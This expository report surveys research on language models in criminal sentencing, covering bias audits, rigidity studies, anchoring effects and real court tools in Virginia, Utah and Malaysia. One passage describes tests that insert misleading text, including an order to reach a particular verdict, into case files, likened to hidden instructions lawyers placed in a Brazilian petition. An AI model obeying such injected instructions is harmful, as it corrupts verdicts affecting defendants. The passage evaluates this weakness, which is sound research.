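Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied cases in which law and justice conflict. They ran six experiments using short written cases, with about 50,000 decisions in total, to compare GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges.

The human participants weighed law against justice, while the models largely followed whichever one the prompt named. When told to follow the law, the models mostly ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons, and when told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules. This differs from ordinary strictness, since a strict judge would presumably still care about the rules after someone mentioned justice. As with OBJECTION's lawyer agent, the outcome depends heavily on the prompt's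 wording.

Requiring the models to give reasons, or providing precedents, changed little. Telling them to consider sympathy for the parties made them somewhat less rigid, as did asking them to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding themselves, but they remained far more rigid than people. Since the models answered differently when predicting a judgment than when recommending one, a benchmark score for predictions may not apply to a system that a court asks for a recommendation.

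Other evidence also suggests that models apply rules more rigidly than people do. GPT-5.6 had few misses on *JusticeAxis*, and most were closest to the rigid reference judgment. In contract experiments described in Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, people sometimes gave up their rights or shared a loss when the other party was in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and treated strict enforcement as morally right as well as legally correct.

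Katz and Zamir also found much less variation among the models' answers than among people's. But the models were consistent on a fixed text, and a model may be much less steady when someone argues with it. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports a study which found that AI "judges" can be "very persuadable". In the Korean knife case, for example, the judge agent changed its ruling after the lawyer agent argued from facts it already had.

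### Consistency and individual treatment

The Cambridge Institute of Criminology considers random variation between judges as unjust as systematic bias. Anyone who agrees can welcome the Haifa result without knowing the correct sentence, because treating like cases alike is part of fair sentencing.

The experiments measure two kinds of variation. In the Haifa study and the Polish exam, judges disagreed about what the same person deserved. Posner and Saran varied the defendant and measured whether the decision changed. The usual reply, that judges need room for mercy, applies to the second kind. A program could in principle remove the first kind and keep the second, for example by giving every desperate thief the same reduced sentence. Katz and Zamir's models showed little of either when told to follow the law.

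The disagreement is largely about which features of a person should count, and who decides. Rule-makers can't foresee every case, so someone has to notice when a rule produces a cruel result. In his lecture, Posner pointed out that law students are as rigid as the models and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. But a judge who is moved by sympathy isn't necessarily being merciful. The judge may sympathise more easily with defendants who speak well or come from a similar background, and so be lenient to people who have no better claim to it. Posner and Saran's results don't show whether the federal judges were being wise or merely susceptible. Posner and Saran think the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old questions about what judging is.

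Philosophers of punishment also disagree about what to compare a machine with. Chiao argues for comparing it with current sentencing, not with an ideal that no court has achieved. A chapter in the same book, *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, replies that nobody can call a change an improvement without knowing what ideal it is meant to serve. The Haifa study compares the models with real judges, as Chiao recommends, but it is open to this objection when it treats "closer to the average" as "more accurate". The models' consistency is a clear gain if the ideal is equal treatment, but if the ideal is a sentence that fits the person, we would also have to test whether the models respond to the right differences between people.

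Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, doubt that consistency removes bias. Their paper is about American judges who use language models to interpret legal texts, not models that set prison terms, but one of its examples involves a sentence. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the court considered whether a sentence increase for "physically restraining" a victim applied to a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. Judge Kevin Newsom prompted three models several times for the phrase's ordinary meaning. In their answers, the phrase consistently required tangible force, and Newsom concluded that the increase should not have applied.

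Pruss and Allen accept that rulings might become more consistent if every judge used the same model and prompt. But they think this would replace the judges' personal biases with less visible ones from the training data and the developers' choices. A judge would also have to decide how much context to include in the question, and that choice can determine the answer. Newsom asked about the phrase "physically restrained" in general, but asking whether this cashier was physically restrained might have produced a different reply. If judges can choose their own models and prompts, Pruss and Allen expect some to try several until they get the answer they want, which would eliminate the gain in consistency.

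However, the size of a bias can change when it is moved. Researchers can test one model with one prompt on thousands of cases before any court uses it, which they can't do with a judge. But an error they miss affects every defendant, like the extra four months in the example. This part of Pruss and Allen's critique is therefore strongest where nobody has tested the model.

Pruss and Allen's other objection would remain even if a model passed every test. A judge who tossed a coin would also remove personal bias from the ruling, but would fail in the duty to decide the case. Pruss and Allen would tolerate models as one flawed source of evidence about the meaning of words, but they oppose using them for tasks that are inherently about values, such as judging. Sentencing is surely such a task. The objection has less force against a judge who reads a model's proposal, weighs the defendant's circumstances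 and gives independent reasons for the sentence. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, likewise want AI to support judges without replacing them.

Posner said in the lecture that in a close case, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". He worries partly that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, so refuting them might not address the real cause. He sees a similar gap between how judges justify their decisions in public and how they reach them. But a human judge also belongs to a hierarchy of courts and responds to legal and social pressures, which Posner thinks would be difficult to reproduce in a machine.

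## Tests for bias and unstable sentences

A counterfactual audit tests whether a model's proposed sentence depends on a detail that should not affect it. Researchers change that detail, keep the rest of the text fixed, and compare the terms the model proposes. For example, if the account of Deng's fraud were rewritten so that he was a woman, the right sentence would still be three years. With enough cases, a consistent difference must come from the changed words. Court statistics rarely support such a firm conclusion, because the men and women in them also committed different crimes.

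A program that gave every offender a year in prison would pass this test, so researchers also need to change details that should matter and check whether the prison term changes. If Deng had taken only 10,000 yuan, the sum would not have been "huge", and his maximum sentence would have been three years instead of ten. A model that proposed five years in both cases would exceed the legal maximum for the smaller sum.

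### 65 details that should not matter

The broadest audit of this kind is *LLMs on Trial*, presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The researchers wrote 161 versions of each of 1,100 Chinese judgments, or 177,100 in all. Each version contains a sentence such as "Defendant is female", and these sentences cover 65 details, which the study calls labels. Some labels describe the defendant or the victim, including gender, ethnicity, religion and savings. Others describe the lawyer, the prosecutor and the judge, or the procedure, such as the level of the court and whether it broadcast the trial online. The researchers left out offences for which a detail has legal weight, as the defendant's occupation does in a bribery case.

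The researchers tested 16 models released between January 2024 and January 2025, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1. Most were small or medium-sized, and few were trained to reason step by step. For the main results, which cover 15 of the models, the researchers set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's word choices.

The study's simplest measure, inconsistency, is the share of judgments in which the answer changes when a label changes. It was 17% for the median model, 7.5% for the most consistent and 59% for the least consistent. This measure ignores the size and direction of the change. It also includes noise, since a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the inconsistency of Microsoft's Phi 4 rose from 17% to 77%, and most of that increase must be noise.

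To measure bias, the researchers looked for changes in a consistent direction. For each label they fitted the equation

ln(1 + *s*) = *γ* + *αT* + *β* + *ε*

where *s* is the proposed term in months, *γ* is a constant and *T* is 1 if the version contains the changed detail and 0 if it doesn't. *β* has a separate value for each judgment, so the equation compares versions of the same case, and *ε* is whatever remains unexplained. The coefficient *α* is roughly the proportional change in the sentence, so 0.05 means about 5% longer.

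The study counts a label as biased if chance alone would produce an effect that large less than 10% of the time. The researchers tested 96 changes, so about ten should appear biased by chance. The median model had 26 biased labels and Phi 4 had 39. Only LFM 40B, with 12, was within the range expected from chance.

Most of the significant effects were below 6%, or about two months on a three-year sentence. The table mostly shows larger ones.

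| Change in the text | Model | Effect on the term | On a 36-month sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant is a woman, not a man | Gemini 1.5 Flash | +11% | +4 months |
| Defendant is a woman, not a man | Phi 4 | −3% | −1 month |
| Defendant is from an ethnic minority, not Han | Mistral NeMo | −13% | −5 months |
| Defendant has no savings, not a million yuan | Mistral NeMo | −12% | −4 months |
| A high court hears the case, not a primary court | Llama 3.1 8B | +10% | +4 months |
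| Judge has no savings, not a million yuan | LFM 7B | −40% | −15 months |

The last row is weak evidence of a prejudice about judges. Real case files don't give the judge's savings, so an unusual statement in the input may have disrupted a small model's output.

The study's detailed results don't support its claim that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts, including leniency towards women. Of the nine models listed with a significant gender effect, six gave women longer terms. Six of the eight with an effect for the defendant's ethnicity gave minority defendants shorter terms, and nearly all those with an effect for wealth were more lenient to penniless defendants. These details did affect the models' sentences, but a court could not assume it knew in which direction.

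Some of the 65 details may also be relevant to sentencing. A judge might reasonably treat a thief with no savings as more desperate than one with a million yuan, yet the study counts any difference in their sentences as bias.

The level of the court is a clearer example. Every model that it significantly affected gave longer terms when a higher court heard the same facts. Higher courts do hear more serious cases, so the court's level helps a model predict sentences. But it isn't a reason to impose a longer one, so a model that relies on it will make bad recommendations even if its predictions are accurate.

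### Whether more accurate models are more biased

The study's third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, tests whether a model's errors are larger for one group than for another. If the court gave 36 months, a model that proposes 30 for a man and 42 for a woman is biased, but its error is six months for both. A model that proposes 36 for the man and 42 for the woman is biased and also has unequal errors. In 13 of the 15 models, far more labels had unequal errors than chance would explain.

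Differences in error add only limited information to the bias results. The average error was 219% of the real sentence, which is possible only if the models often proposed terms that were far too long. When a model's proposed term is already too long, any detail that lengthens it also increases the error. Mistral NeMo, for example, gave women longer terms, and its error was 5.2 months larger for them.

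The average error was 65 months, or more than five years, so a bias of two or even five months is small by comparison. The models are so inaccurate that a court would have to reject them before it considered whether they were fair.

The study reports that more accurate models tended to be more biased. Across the 15 models, the correlation between the average error and the number of biased labels was −0.70. The researchers suggest that a model that learns to predict courts' decisions better also learns their prejudices. This is plausible and consistent with the effect of court level.

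However, noise could produce the same pattern. The study counts only effects that stand out from random variation, so it can miss strong biases in an erratic model. Raising the temperature to 1 cut Phi 4's biased labels from 39 to 12, although nothing suggests that randomness made the model fairer. The correlation also depends heavily on LFM 40B, which had both the largest error and the fewest biased labels. Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.42, which could easily be chance among 14 models.

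A better test would use systems such as MSR² that are trained on past sentences. If the researchers' explanation is right, bias should grow as training makes the predictions more accurate.

### One theft, many sentences

To interpret an audit, researchers need to know how much a model's answers vary when nothing important changes. Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025), in *Bias or Justice?*, wrote Polish indictments for the theft of a smartphone from a shop. In each one, a person with no criminal record hides the phone in a jacket and gets about 50 metres before security guards stop the defendant and recover the phone undamaged. They asked three models for a verdict.

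In the experiment on gender, every defendant was a warehouse worker, and the men differed only in name. Mixtral 8x7B still gave these men sentences ranging from zero to 40 months, with an average of 8.9 months and the middle half between 6 and 12. Polish law allows three months to five years for theft, so a check against the statutory range would have accepted the 40-month sentence.

The models in the Haifa experiment varied less than human judges, but consistency evidently depends on the model and the prompt. Mixtral is an older open model, and its prompt didn't specify an answer format. A defendant it sentenced to 40 months could not have known that another run might have given six months.

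This instability also makes bias hard to measure. Mixtral gave women an average of 6.6 months, 2.3 fewer than men, but the difference was not statistically significant. For Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 9B, the gap was half a month or less. Struniawski and colleagues found a significant gender difference in Llama's suspended sentences, which averaged 23.4 months for men and 20.9 for women.

The lack of a statistically significant difference in prison terms is weak evidence of fairness. If the prison terms a model gives for the same case have a standard deviation of six months, researchers need about 140 indictments per group for an 80% chance of detecting a two-month difference between groups. This study used 50 to 100 indictments per experiment.

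Some other differences were large enough to detect. Gemma gave sentences averaging 4.5 months to women born in Warsaw and 2.4 months to women born in cities in the Middle East and Africa. Mixtral's sentences averaged 5.3 months for defendants with a law degree and 8.0 months for those with a technical secondary education. However, the researchers changed the defendant's job and wage along with the education, so any of the three could explain that gap. They also compared many pairs of groups, which makes a few chance findings likely.

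In a follow-up, *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments*, Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025) varied the defendant's gender, the number of children from none to five, and the value of the stolen item from 1,000 to 10,000 zloty. They tested Llama 2 70B and Mixtral at temperature 0. The sentences differed significantly, particularly for women with children.

The researchers treat the item's value as legally irrelevant, which is questionable because a larger loss is a common reason for a longer sentence, as it is in the Chinese guidelines. Someone who thinks the value should count would say that a model that responds to it passes the converse test. A counterfactual audit therefore depends on a legal judgment about which details matter, and that judgment can't be derived from the statistics.

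Temperature 0 made the answers repeatable, but it also hid the variation that Mixtral had shown earlier. In trials at a temperature of 0.7, the models often invented legal grounds or gave no clear sentence. If a model's answers would otherwise range from 6 to 12 months, a low temperature makes it repeat one of them but doesn't make that sentence right.

### Victims and prestige

Details about the victim can affect a sentence as much as details about the defendant. Every model that *LLMs on Trial* lists with a significant effect for the victim's ethnicity gave longer sentences, by up to 8%, when the victim belonged to a minority. The virtuous victim effect, the tendency to judge victims as more moral than non-victims who behave the same way, was larger in models than in people and could lengthen sentences further.

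Halo effects were slightly weaker in models than in people, but Mixtral gave law graduates shorter terms, which suggests that a defendant's prestige can still affect a prison sentence. A fair comparison would give judges and models the same altered case and ask both for a term in months.

### From a changed answer to a changed sentence

An audit shows that certain words changed a model's answer. It doesn't measure the effect on a defendant, which depends on how the judge uses that answer. A four-month difference between proposed sentences could have no effect if the judge ignored the proposal, or add four months to the actual sentence if the judge copied it.

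These audits also don't show that a model is more biased than a court. No human judge read the altered versions in *LLMs on Trial*. A judge who read two versions of the same case would probably remember the first, but researchers can give different versions to different judges. The war-crimes experiment did this to compare federal judges with GPT-4o.

Another limitation is that *LLMs on Trial* states the changed detail in one sentence inserted near the start of the file. Some versions add an instruction to believe that sentence if the rest of the file contradicts it. A real file reveals a defendant's gender, for example, through names, relatives and the wording of witness statements. The inserted sentence may draw the model's attention to a detail it would otherwise overlook. But the detail could also have a larger effect in a real file, where many parts of the text indicate the same thing.

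Bias could also enter a pipeline at steps that a test of a single model does not cover. JurisMMA, for example, searches for precedents that resemble its summary of the case. If the summary mentions that the defendant is a woman, the search may return more cases with female defendants, and any past leniency or harshness towards them could influence the proposed term.

The models in these audits are also old. *LLMs on Trial* found no link between a model's release date and its bias, but its models came out within about a year of each other. The audits by Struniawski and colleagues used models from the same period or earlier. None of these audits tested GPT-5.6 or the other recent models in *JusticeAxis*, so a court can't use the figures to determine how biased a current model would be.

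### Changes that should alter the answer

In May 2026, Chen, Cai and colleagues ran both kinds of test on a newer model, GPT-5.2, alone and inside LexGuard, their pipeline in which a solver applies encoded statutes. They scored the articles of law that each system chose, not the prison term.

The converse test uses pairs of short cases in which one version contains a legally decisive change. In a bribery case, for example, the changed version adds that the offender had surrendered, which brings in Article 67. After such changes, GPT-5.2 alone chose exactly the right articles 69% of the time, and LexGuard did so 77% of the time. On a score that gives credit for partly correct answers, GPT-5.2 alone got 74% and LexGuard got 84%.

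GPT-5.2 therefore gave a wrong set of articles in 31% of these cases. It probably failed to account for the decisive change less often, because it could have accounted for that change and still got another article wrong.

To test irrelevant changes, the researchers added misleading text to the case, such as an invented legal authority or an order to reach a particular verdict. These additions resemble the hidden instructions that lawyers put in the Brazilian petition. After the additions, GPT-5.2 kept the same list of articles in 6% of cases, and LexGuard in 26%.

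These figures are so poor partly because the scoring was strict. The cases involved about five articles each, and adding or dropping even one counted as a change. Even without the misleading text, LexGuard's list matched the court's exactly in only about 5% to 11% of cases. Some of the changes may also be ordinary noise. On a score from 0 to 1 that gives credit for each correct article, GPT-5.2 got 0.40 with the misleading text and LexGuard got 0.56. The solver helped considerably, but the misleading text still easily changed the pipeline's output.

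LexGuard's design also gives it some protection against bias. Its encoded rules don't include legally irrelevant traits such as gender or wealth, so the solver can't use them to select an article or a sentencing range. These traits could still affect which facts the language model extracts or which term the pipeline chooses within the range. The experiment with misleading text doesn't measure either effect.

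Measuring them by running LexGuard once on all 177,100 versions from *LLMs on Trial* would cost roughly $14,500, at about 8 cents a case. The researchers would need to compare the prison terms as well as the articles. Article 266 covers Deng's fraud whether he took 10,000 yuan or 50,000, so a system that ignored the difference would still choose the right article but could add years to his sentence.

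## What judges do with a machine's recommendation

The usual safeguard against a biased or mistaken proposal is that a judge makes the final decision, and some laws require this. Studies of real courts find that judges often override machine advice, so there is little evidence so far that they simply copy it. But nearly all of these studies concern risk scores, and overriding the advice doesn't necessarily correct its errors.

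### How a number pulls a sentence

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which German trial judges, with more than 15 years' experience on average, set a sentence in a fictional rape case. The prosecutor's demand came from a non-expert, a computer science student playing the role. Judges who considered a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months, a difference equal to more than a third of the 22-month gap between the demands.

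Even a number that people know to be random can influence a sentence. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), junior lawyers rolled dice to set the prosecutor's demand in a shoplifting case. The dice were loaded to give either three or nine months on probation. Lawyers who rolled the higher number gave longer sentences, although 79% of participants called the demand irrelevant to their decision (Englich, 2006, *Blind or Biased?*). Experience didn't reduce the bias in these studies, though experienced judges felt more certain of their answers.

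Mussweiler and colleagues think that asking whether a 34-month sentence is right brings to mind the facts that would justify it. Warnings don't seem to help, since in experiments outside the law, people who knew about this anchoring effect and its direction still showed it.

The early experiments may exaggerate how much a demand influences the sentence in a courtroom. Many of them asked participants whether the demand was too high or too low before asking for a sentence, and Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) point out in *Combined Anchoring* that the effect can disappear without that question. They left it out when they gave 475 German law students a manslaughter file with demands from both sides. The prosecution asked for 105 or 153 months and the defence for 27 or 75. Both demands still influenced the sentences, and their order made no difference.

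A machine's proposal would compete with the lawyers' figures, but it is unclear how much this would protect judges from anchoring on the machine's figure. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences possibly making court rulings biased* summarises research in which a counter-demand did little to weaken the main anchor.

Moving towards a proposed number can also be sensible. Imhoff and Nickolaus note that a judge who follows a party's demand may be using it as information, and a proposal from a pipeline that predicts the usual sentence well is informative too. But the lawyers who rolled dice moved towards a number that had no bearing on the case, so judges would probably move towards a bad proposal as well. If a model's proposals for women were four months too long, and judges moved towards them as strongly as in the rape experiment, women's sentences would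 be about six weeks longer.

Deference to automated advice is often called automation bias. A deferential judge stops checking because the machine seems to have done the work, whereas an anchored judge still weighs the case but ends up too close to the machine's number. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign of such deference in studies of courts. In one laboratory study they review, participants changed their predictions about defendants in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, the advice made participants more accurate, but less accurate than if they had copied it.

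### Risk scores at sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies such as theft, fraud and drug offences. The aim was to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. The guidelines recommended an alternative punishment for anyone who scored below a cutoff, but judges were free to ignore the recommendation.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the scores. They compared offenders just below the cutoff with offenders just above it. The two groups were almost identical in risk, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff must come from the recommendation. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated that offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison and got sentences about 23% shorter. But judges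 diverted fewer than half of the offenders the tool recommended for diversion.

The recommendations didn't reduce imprisonment or crime overall. The *Online Appendix* (2023) compares how outcomes changed for offenders the tool covered and for those it didn't, among about 64,600 defendants. Relative to the others, the share of covered offenders who went to jail or prison rose by about 1 percentage point, from 79%, after the tool arrived. Their sentences became about 4% longer, and the share with a new felony conviction within three years rose by 0.8 points, from 19%. None of these changes was statistically significant. Judges had apparently shifted prison time from low-scoring offenders to high-scoring ones.

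One reason is that the judges considered more than the risk of reoffending. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. At the same risk score, young defendants got terms roughly a quarter shorter than older ones. The tool still raised their chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. This is much of what defenders of judicial discretion hope for, because the score measured risk but not how much blame a 19-year-old deserved.

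The tool also wasn't very good at predicting reoffending. Given one offender who later reoffended and one who did not, it scored the first higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac built their own model with much more data and reached only 59%. A judge who ignored the score therefore gave up little useful information. Judges seem to have noticed this, since the tool's influence faded over time.

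The same discretion worked against Black defendants, who got terms 12% to 24% longer than other defendants with the same risk score. The 24% figure controls only for the score, so some of that gap reflects differences in the offences. The gap fell to about 14% when Stevenson and Doleac also compared defendants with the same guideline sentence, and to 12% when they also accounted for which judge decided the case. Judges might have given longer terms because they knew that some defendants were riskier than their scores implied. To check this, the researchers added a second risk score that used race as a predictor, and the gap hardly changed.

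Judges gave Black defendants longer sentences even before the tool arrived, so the gap afterward doesn't show that the tool made sentencing more unequal. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparity grew statewide, though they could not rule out a moderate increase. It did grow in the courts that seemed to follow the tool most closely, both because Black defendants were less likely to score as low-risk and because judges were more willing to excuse a high score when the defendant was white.

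Advice may also change which sentences judges are willing to risk. Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders that could only raise the recommended maximum, and offenders just above its cutoff got terms 34% longer than those just below. Yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover, since they could point to the assessment if someone they released reoffended. If so, a proposed prison term could give judges the same cover for a harsh sentence.

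### Bail advice in Wisconsin and Utah

Virginia introduced its score everywhere at once, so researchers had to infer its effects. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of a tool called the PSA. The trial covered pretrial release rather than sentencing, in which judges decided whether to release an arrested person on a promise to return or to require cash bail. The PSA uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and recommends one of those two options. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff gave the judge the PSA printout only if the case number ended in an even digit.

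*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Measuring mistakes was difficult because nobody can know how a person held on bail would have behaved if released. But because cases were randomised, the two groups should contain about the same proportion of people who would behave well if released. If judges release more of these people in one group, they must be imposing unnecessary bail on fewer. The researchers can therefore compare error rates between the groups without knowing the error rate in either.

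The PSA made no significant difference to those errors, and judges did not seem to get better at choosing which recommendations to override. The PSA alone did worse than the judges, as did a language model that the researchers tested as a replacement for the judges. The judges in the trial saw only the PSA, not the language model's output.

A second trial took place in four Utah counties, where judges decided bail from a short police statement and other papers, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases from this trial. The table combines its figures with the Wisconsin counts in an earlier version of the study by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024). "Release" means release without cash bail.

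| | Dane County, Wisconsin | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release | 64% | 65% |
| Judges released, without seeing the PSA | 75% | 18% |
| Judges released, after seeing the PSA | 74% | 24% |
| Judges agreed with the PSA, without seeing it | 70% | 42% |
| Judges agreed with the PSA, after seeing it | 76% | 48% |

The PSA recommended release about equally often in Wisconsin and Utah, but the Wisconsin judges were more lenient than the tool and the Utah judges were far harsher. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about six percentage points in both states, a small effect that left most of the disagreement in place. The Utah judges worked alone from a few documents and so had the most to gain from deferring to the tool, yet they still required bail in most of the cases where it recommended release.

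Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 American judges, a minority of whom beat the algorithm by overriding it. These judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. Judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. Letting judges override the algorithm therefore helps some defendants and harms others, depending on the judge.

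### From a score to a proposed term

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which judges or other people with legal training set a sentence after seeing a language model's recommendation or draft, though some may exist. Without such experiments, the risk-score studies are the closest evidence from real courts. There are several reasons to expect judges to follow a proposed sentence more closely than a score.

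A pipeline recommends a sentence in months, the same unit as the judge's decision. The demands in the anchoring experiments did too, whereas a risk score leaves the judge to choose a number. A judge can also dismiss a risk score as answering a different question, which is harder to do with a proposed term. The Virginia judges could accept that a young offender was likely to reoffend and still be lenient. A model trained on past sentences may already have learned that leniency, which would remove one of the judges' main reasons for disagreeing with it.

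The amount of work a recommendation saves also affects what a judge does with it. A risk score saves almost none, while a drafted judgment could save hours, but only if the judge accepts most of it. A judge who disagrees has to change the recommended sentence and rewrite the reasons for it.

However, judges would probably trust a pipeline less if they often saw it make mistakes. On Chinese benchmarks, prison terms are in the right band less than half the time, so mistakes would be common. The Virginia judges relied less on their tool as they got used to it, and a pipeline that kept missing local rules might lose influence the same way.

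Written reasons could help a judge by giving them more to check than a bare score does, but could also hurt by supplying the supporting facts that, on Mussweiler and colleagues' account, make an anchor persuasive. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a paper on how people supervise AI agents, cites experiments outside the courts that found both effects. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, explanations also raised reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people were better at telling them apart when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

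This suggests that the form of the reasons matters more than their length. In Deng's fraud case, PLJP cited the right article, so checking its citation would not reveal that the Hunan notice was missing. An experienced judge in Hunan would presumably know the threshold, but MSR²'s record of searches would help a new judge more than PLJP's citation would.

Researchers could test whether judges correct a machine's errors by giving them the same case file with no recommendation, a correct one, or one that omits a local rule that would lengthen the sentence. If judges who saw the faulty recommendation gave shorter sentences than those who saw none, their review would not have fully corrected the error. Adding written reasons to half of the recommendations would show whether the reasons help judges notice the omission or persuade them to overlook it.

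### When a signature is a decision

Lumbroso's paper is mostly about AI agents that write software, but it uses Virginia as an example of failed oversight. A judge decided every case there, and the state counted how often judges complied with the guidelines. The recommendation appeared as a ticked box on a cover sheet. Judges had to give written reasons only when they sentenced outside the guideline range, and the recommendation widened that range to include diversion, so a judge could divert a low-risk offender or jail the same offender without explaining either choice.

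Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as approval that would have been given whatever the proposal contained. A signature can't rule this out, because a judge who studied a proposal and agreed with it signs the same way as one who never read it. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove rubber-stamping, since a good system should often be right. Frequent overrides are equally ambiguous, as the race gap in Virginia shows.

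The paper recommends stating, for each important choice, a condition that would have reversed it. In Deng's case, a judge might write that the minimum is three years because the Hunan notice treats 50,000 yuan as "huge", and that a smaller proven loss would lower the range. Another lawyer can then check the notice and the evidence for the sum, whereas "I have considered the recommendation and agree" gives no reasons to check.

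Lumbroso also proposes a way to test such records. A second reader, who sees only the record, predicts whether the decision would change if a particular fact changed. For a pipeline, researchers can change that fact, run the system again and see whether the prediction was right. A judge would remember the case, so for the human part of the decision, the reader can still make a prediction but researchers can't check it this way.

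A judge could still adopt the machine's number and invent a condition afterwards. Lumbroso concedes that judges may use required reasons to rationalise their decisions instead of being constrained by them, and that the Virginia study can't show whether requiring reasons would have narrowed the race gap. The proposal is more convincing as a way to make decisions checkable than to make them fair. Some courts already require judges to explain their decisions. In *Curtis v. Finneran* (1980), a civil case, New Jersey's Supreme Court reversed a judgment because the judge had not explained how he arrived at the sum he awarded.

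The timing of the review may matter more than the paperwork. Lumbroso cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on bad AI advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it, though they liked this arrangement less. Psychologists also know that warning people about an anchoring number doesn't undo its effect, but a judge can avoid the anchor by writing down a sentence before seeing the machine's. This requires the judge to read the case file first, so the court will save much less time.

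A court that keeps the judge's first figure can also measure the machine's influence. Suppose a judge first writes 48 months, sees a proposal of 36 and imposes 42. The judge has moved half of the way:

(48 − 42) / (48 − 36) = 0.5

One such figure means little, because the proposal may have reminded the judge of a factor that justified a shorter term. But over hundreds of cases, a court could see whether judges move as far towards proposals with a known error as towards sound ones, and whether they move further for some groups of defendants than for others. Researchers found the race gap in Virginia only by analysing thousands of sentences together.

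## Sentencing tools in use in courts

Judges in Malaysia and China already see machine-proposed sentences in real cases, though mostly from tools much simpler than JurisMMA or L4L. Headline figures about AI in courts give little idea of how common this is. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Current and emerging uses of AI in courts and tribunals* cites a count of 160 AI tools worldwide, but these do many kinds of court work. Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* reports that China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI had a role in every verdict, but that role can be as small as suggesting a statute. Other systems are only designs, including Lee's for Korean drink-driving fines.

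### Malaysia's sentencing tool

In February 2020, the magistrates' court in Kota Kinabalu, in the Malaysian state of Sabah, began using a sentencing tool in drug cases. The judiciary had developed it with Sarawak Information Systems, a state government company. The tool is a statistical program, not a language model. A judge enters details such as the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, plus the quantity in drug cases, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026). The tool then recommends a sentence based on what courts in Sabah and neighbouring Sarawak gave in comparable cases. The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) reports that the tool at first covered only drug possession and rape.

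In an early case, *Denis v Public Prosecutor*, the defendant had 0.01 grams of methamphetamine, and the tool suggested ten months in prison. The magistrate imposed twelve to deter others, and the High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why. The Sun's *AI must remain assistive tool not decision maker says former judge* describes what seems to be the same case and adds that the recommendation came with a probability of 54%. This is presumably the tool's estimate of how likely a court was to give that sentence. If so, the magistrate was given a prediction labelled as a recommendation, and it was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

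In 2025 the High Court in Sandakan upheld another ten-month sentence that the tool had recommended. This defendant had 0.07 grams, seven times as much as Denis. Both amounts are tiny, and other details may have offset the difference. But a defendant would need to see the algorithm or the comparable cases to know how much the quantity mattered.

The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, found that judges followed the tool's recommendation in a third of cases, according to Reuters' *As courts test AI sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022). Some judges gave lighter sentences because of mitigating factors, and others gave heavier ones as a deterrent. As in Virginia, judges were clearly not just copying the tool, but its recommendations may still have anchored their decisions. For example, the magistrate who gave Denis twelve months instead of the recommended ten counts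 as departing from the recommendation, but might have given him six months or eighteen without it.

The think tank also thought the data, which covered only 2014 to 2019, was somewhat limited. The developers had removed race from the algorithm but kept nationality and occupation, either of which may partly stand in for race. In an interview for Liew's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, the region's chief judge, Abang Iskandar, gave a slightly different list of inputs that included gender and past acquittals. "Acquittals" may be a slip for "convictions". If not, the tool takes account of cases in which a court found the person not guilty.

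Hamid Ismail, a lawyer in Sabah, appealed after a magistrate gave his client the sentence an AI tool had recommended for a minor drug offence. He told Reuters that Malaysia's Criminal Procedure Code does not provide for AI in court, and that young magistrates might accept the recommendation without question because "the AI acts like a senior judge". Another lawyer, Purshotaman Puvanendran, saw little new in such recommendations, saying that prosecutors already tell courts the usual sentence for an offence (Mohanakrishnan, 2021, *Artificial intelligence in M'sian courts sends shivers*).

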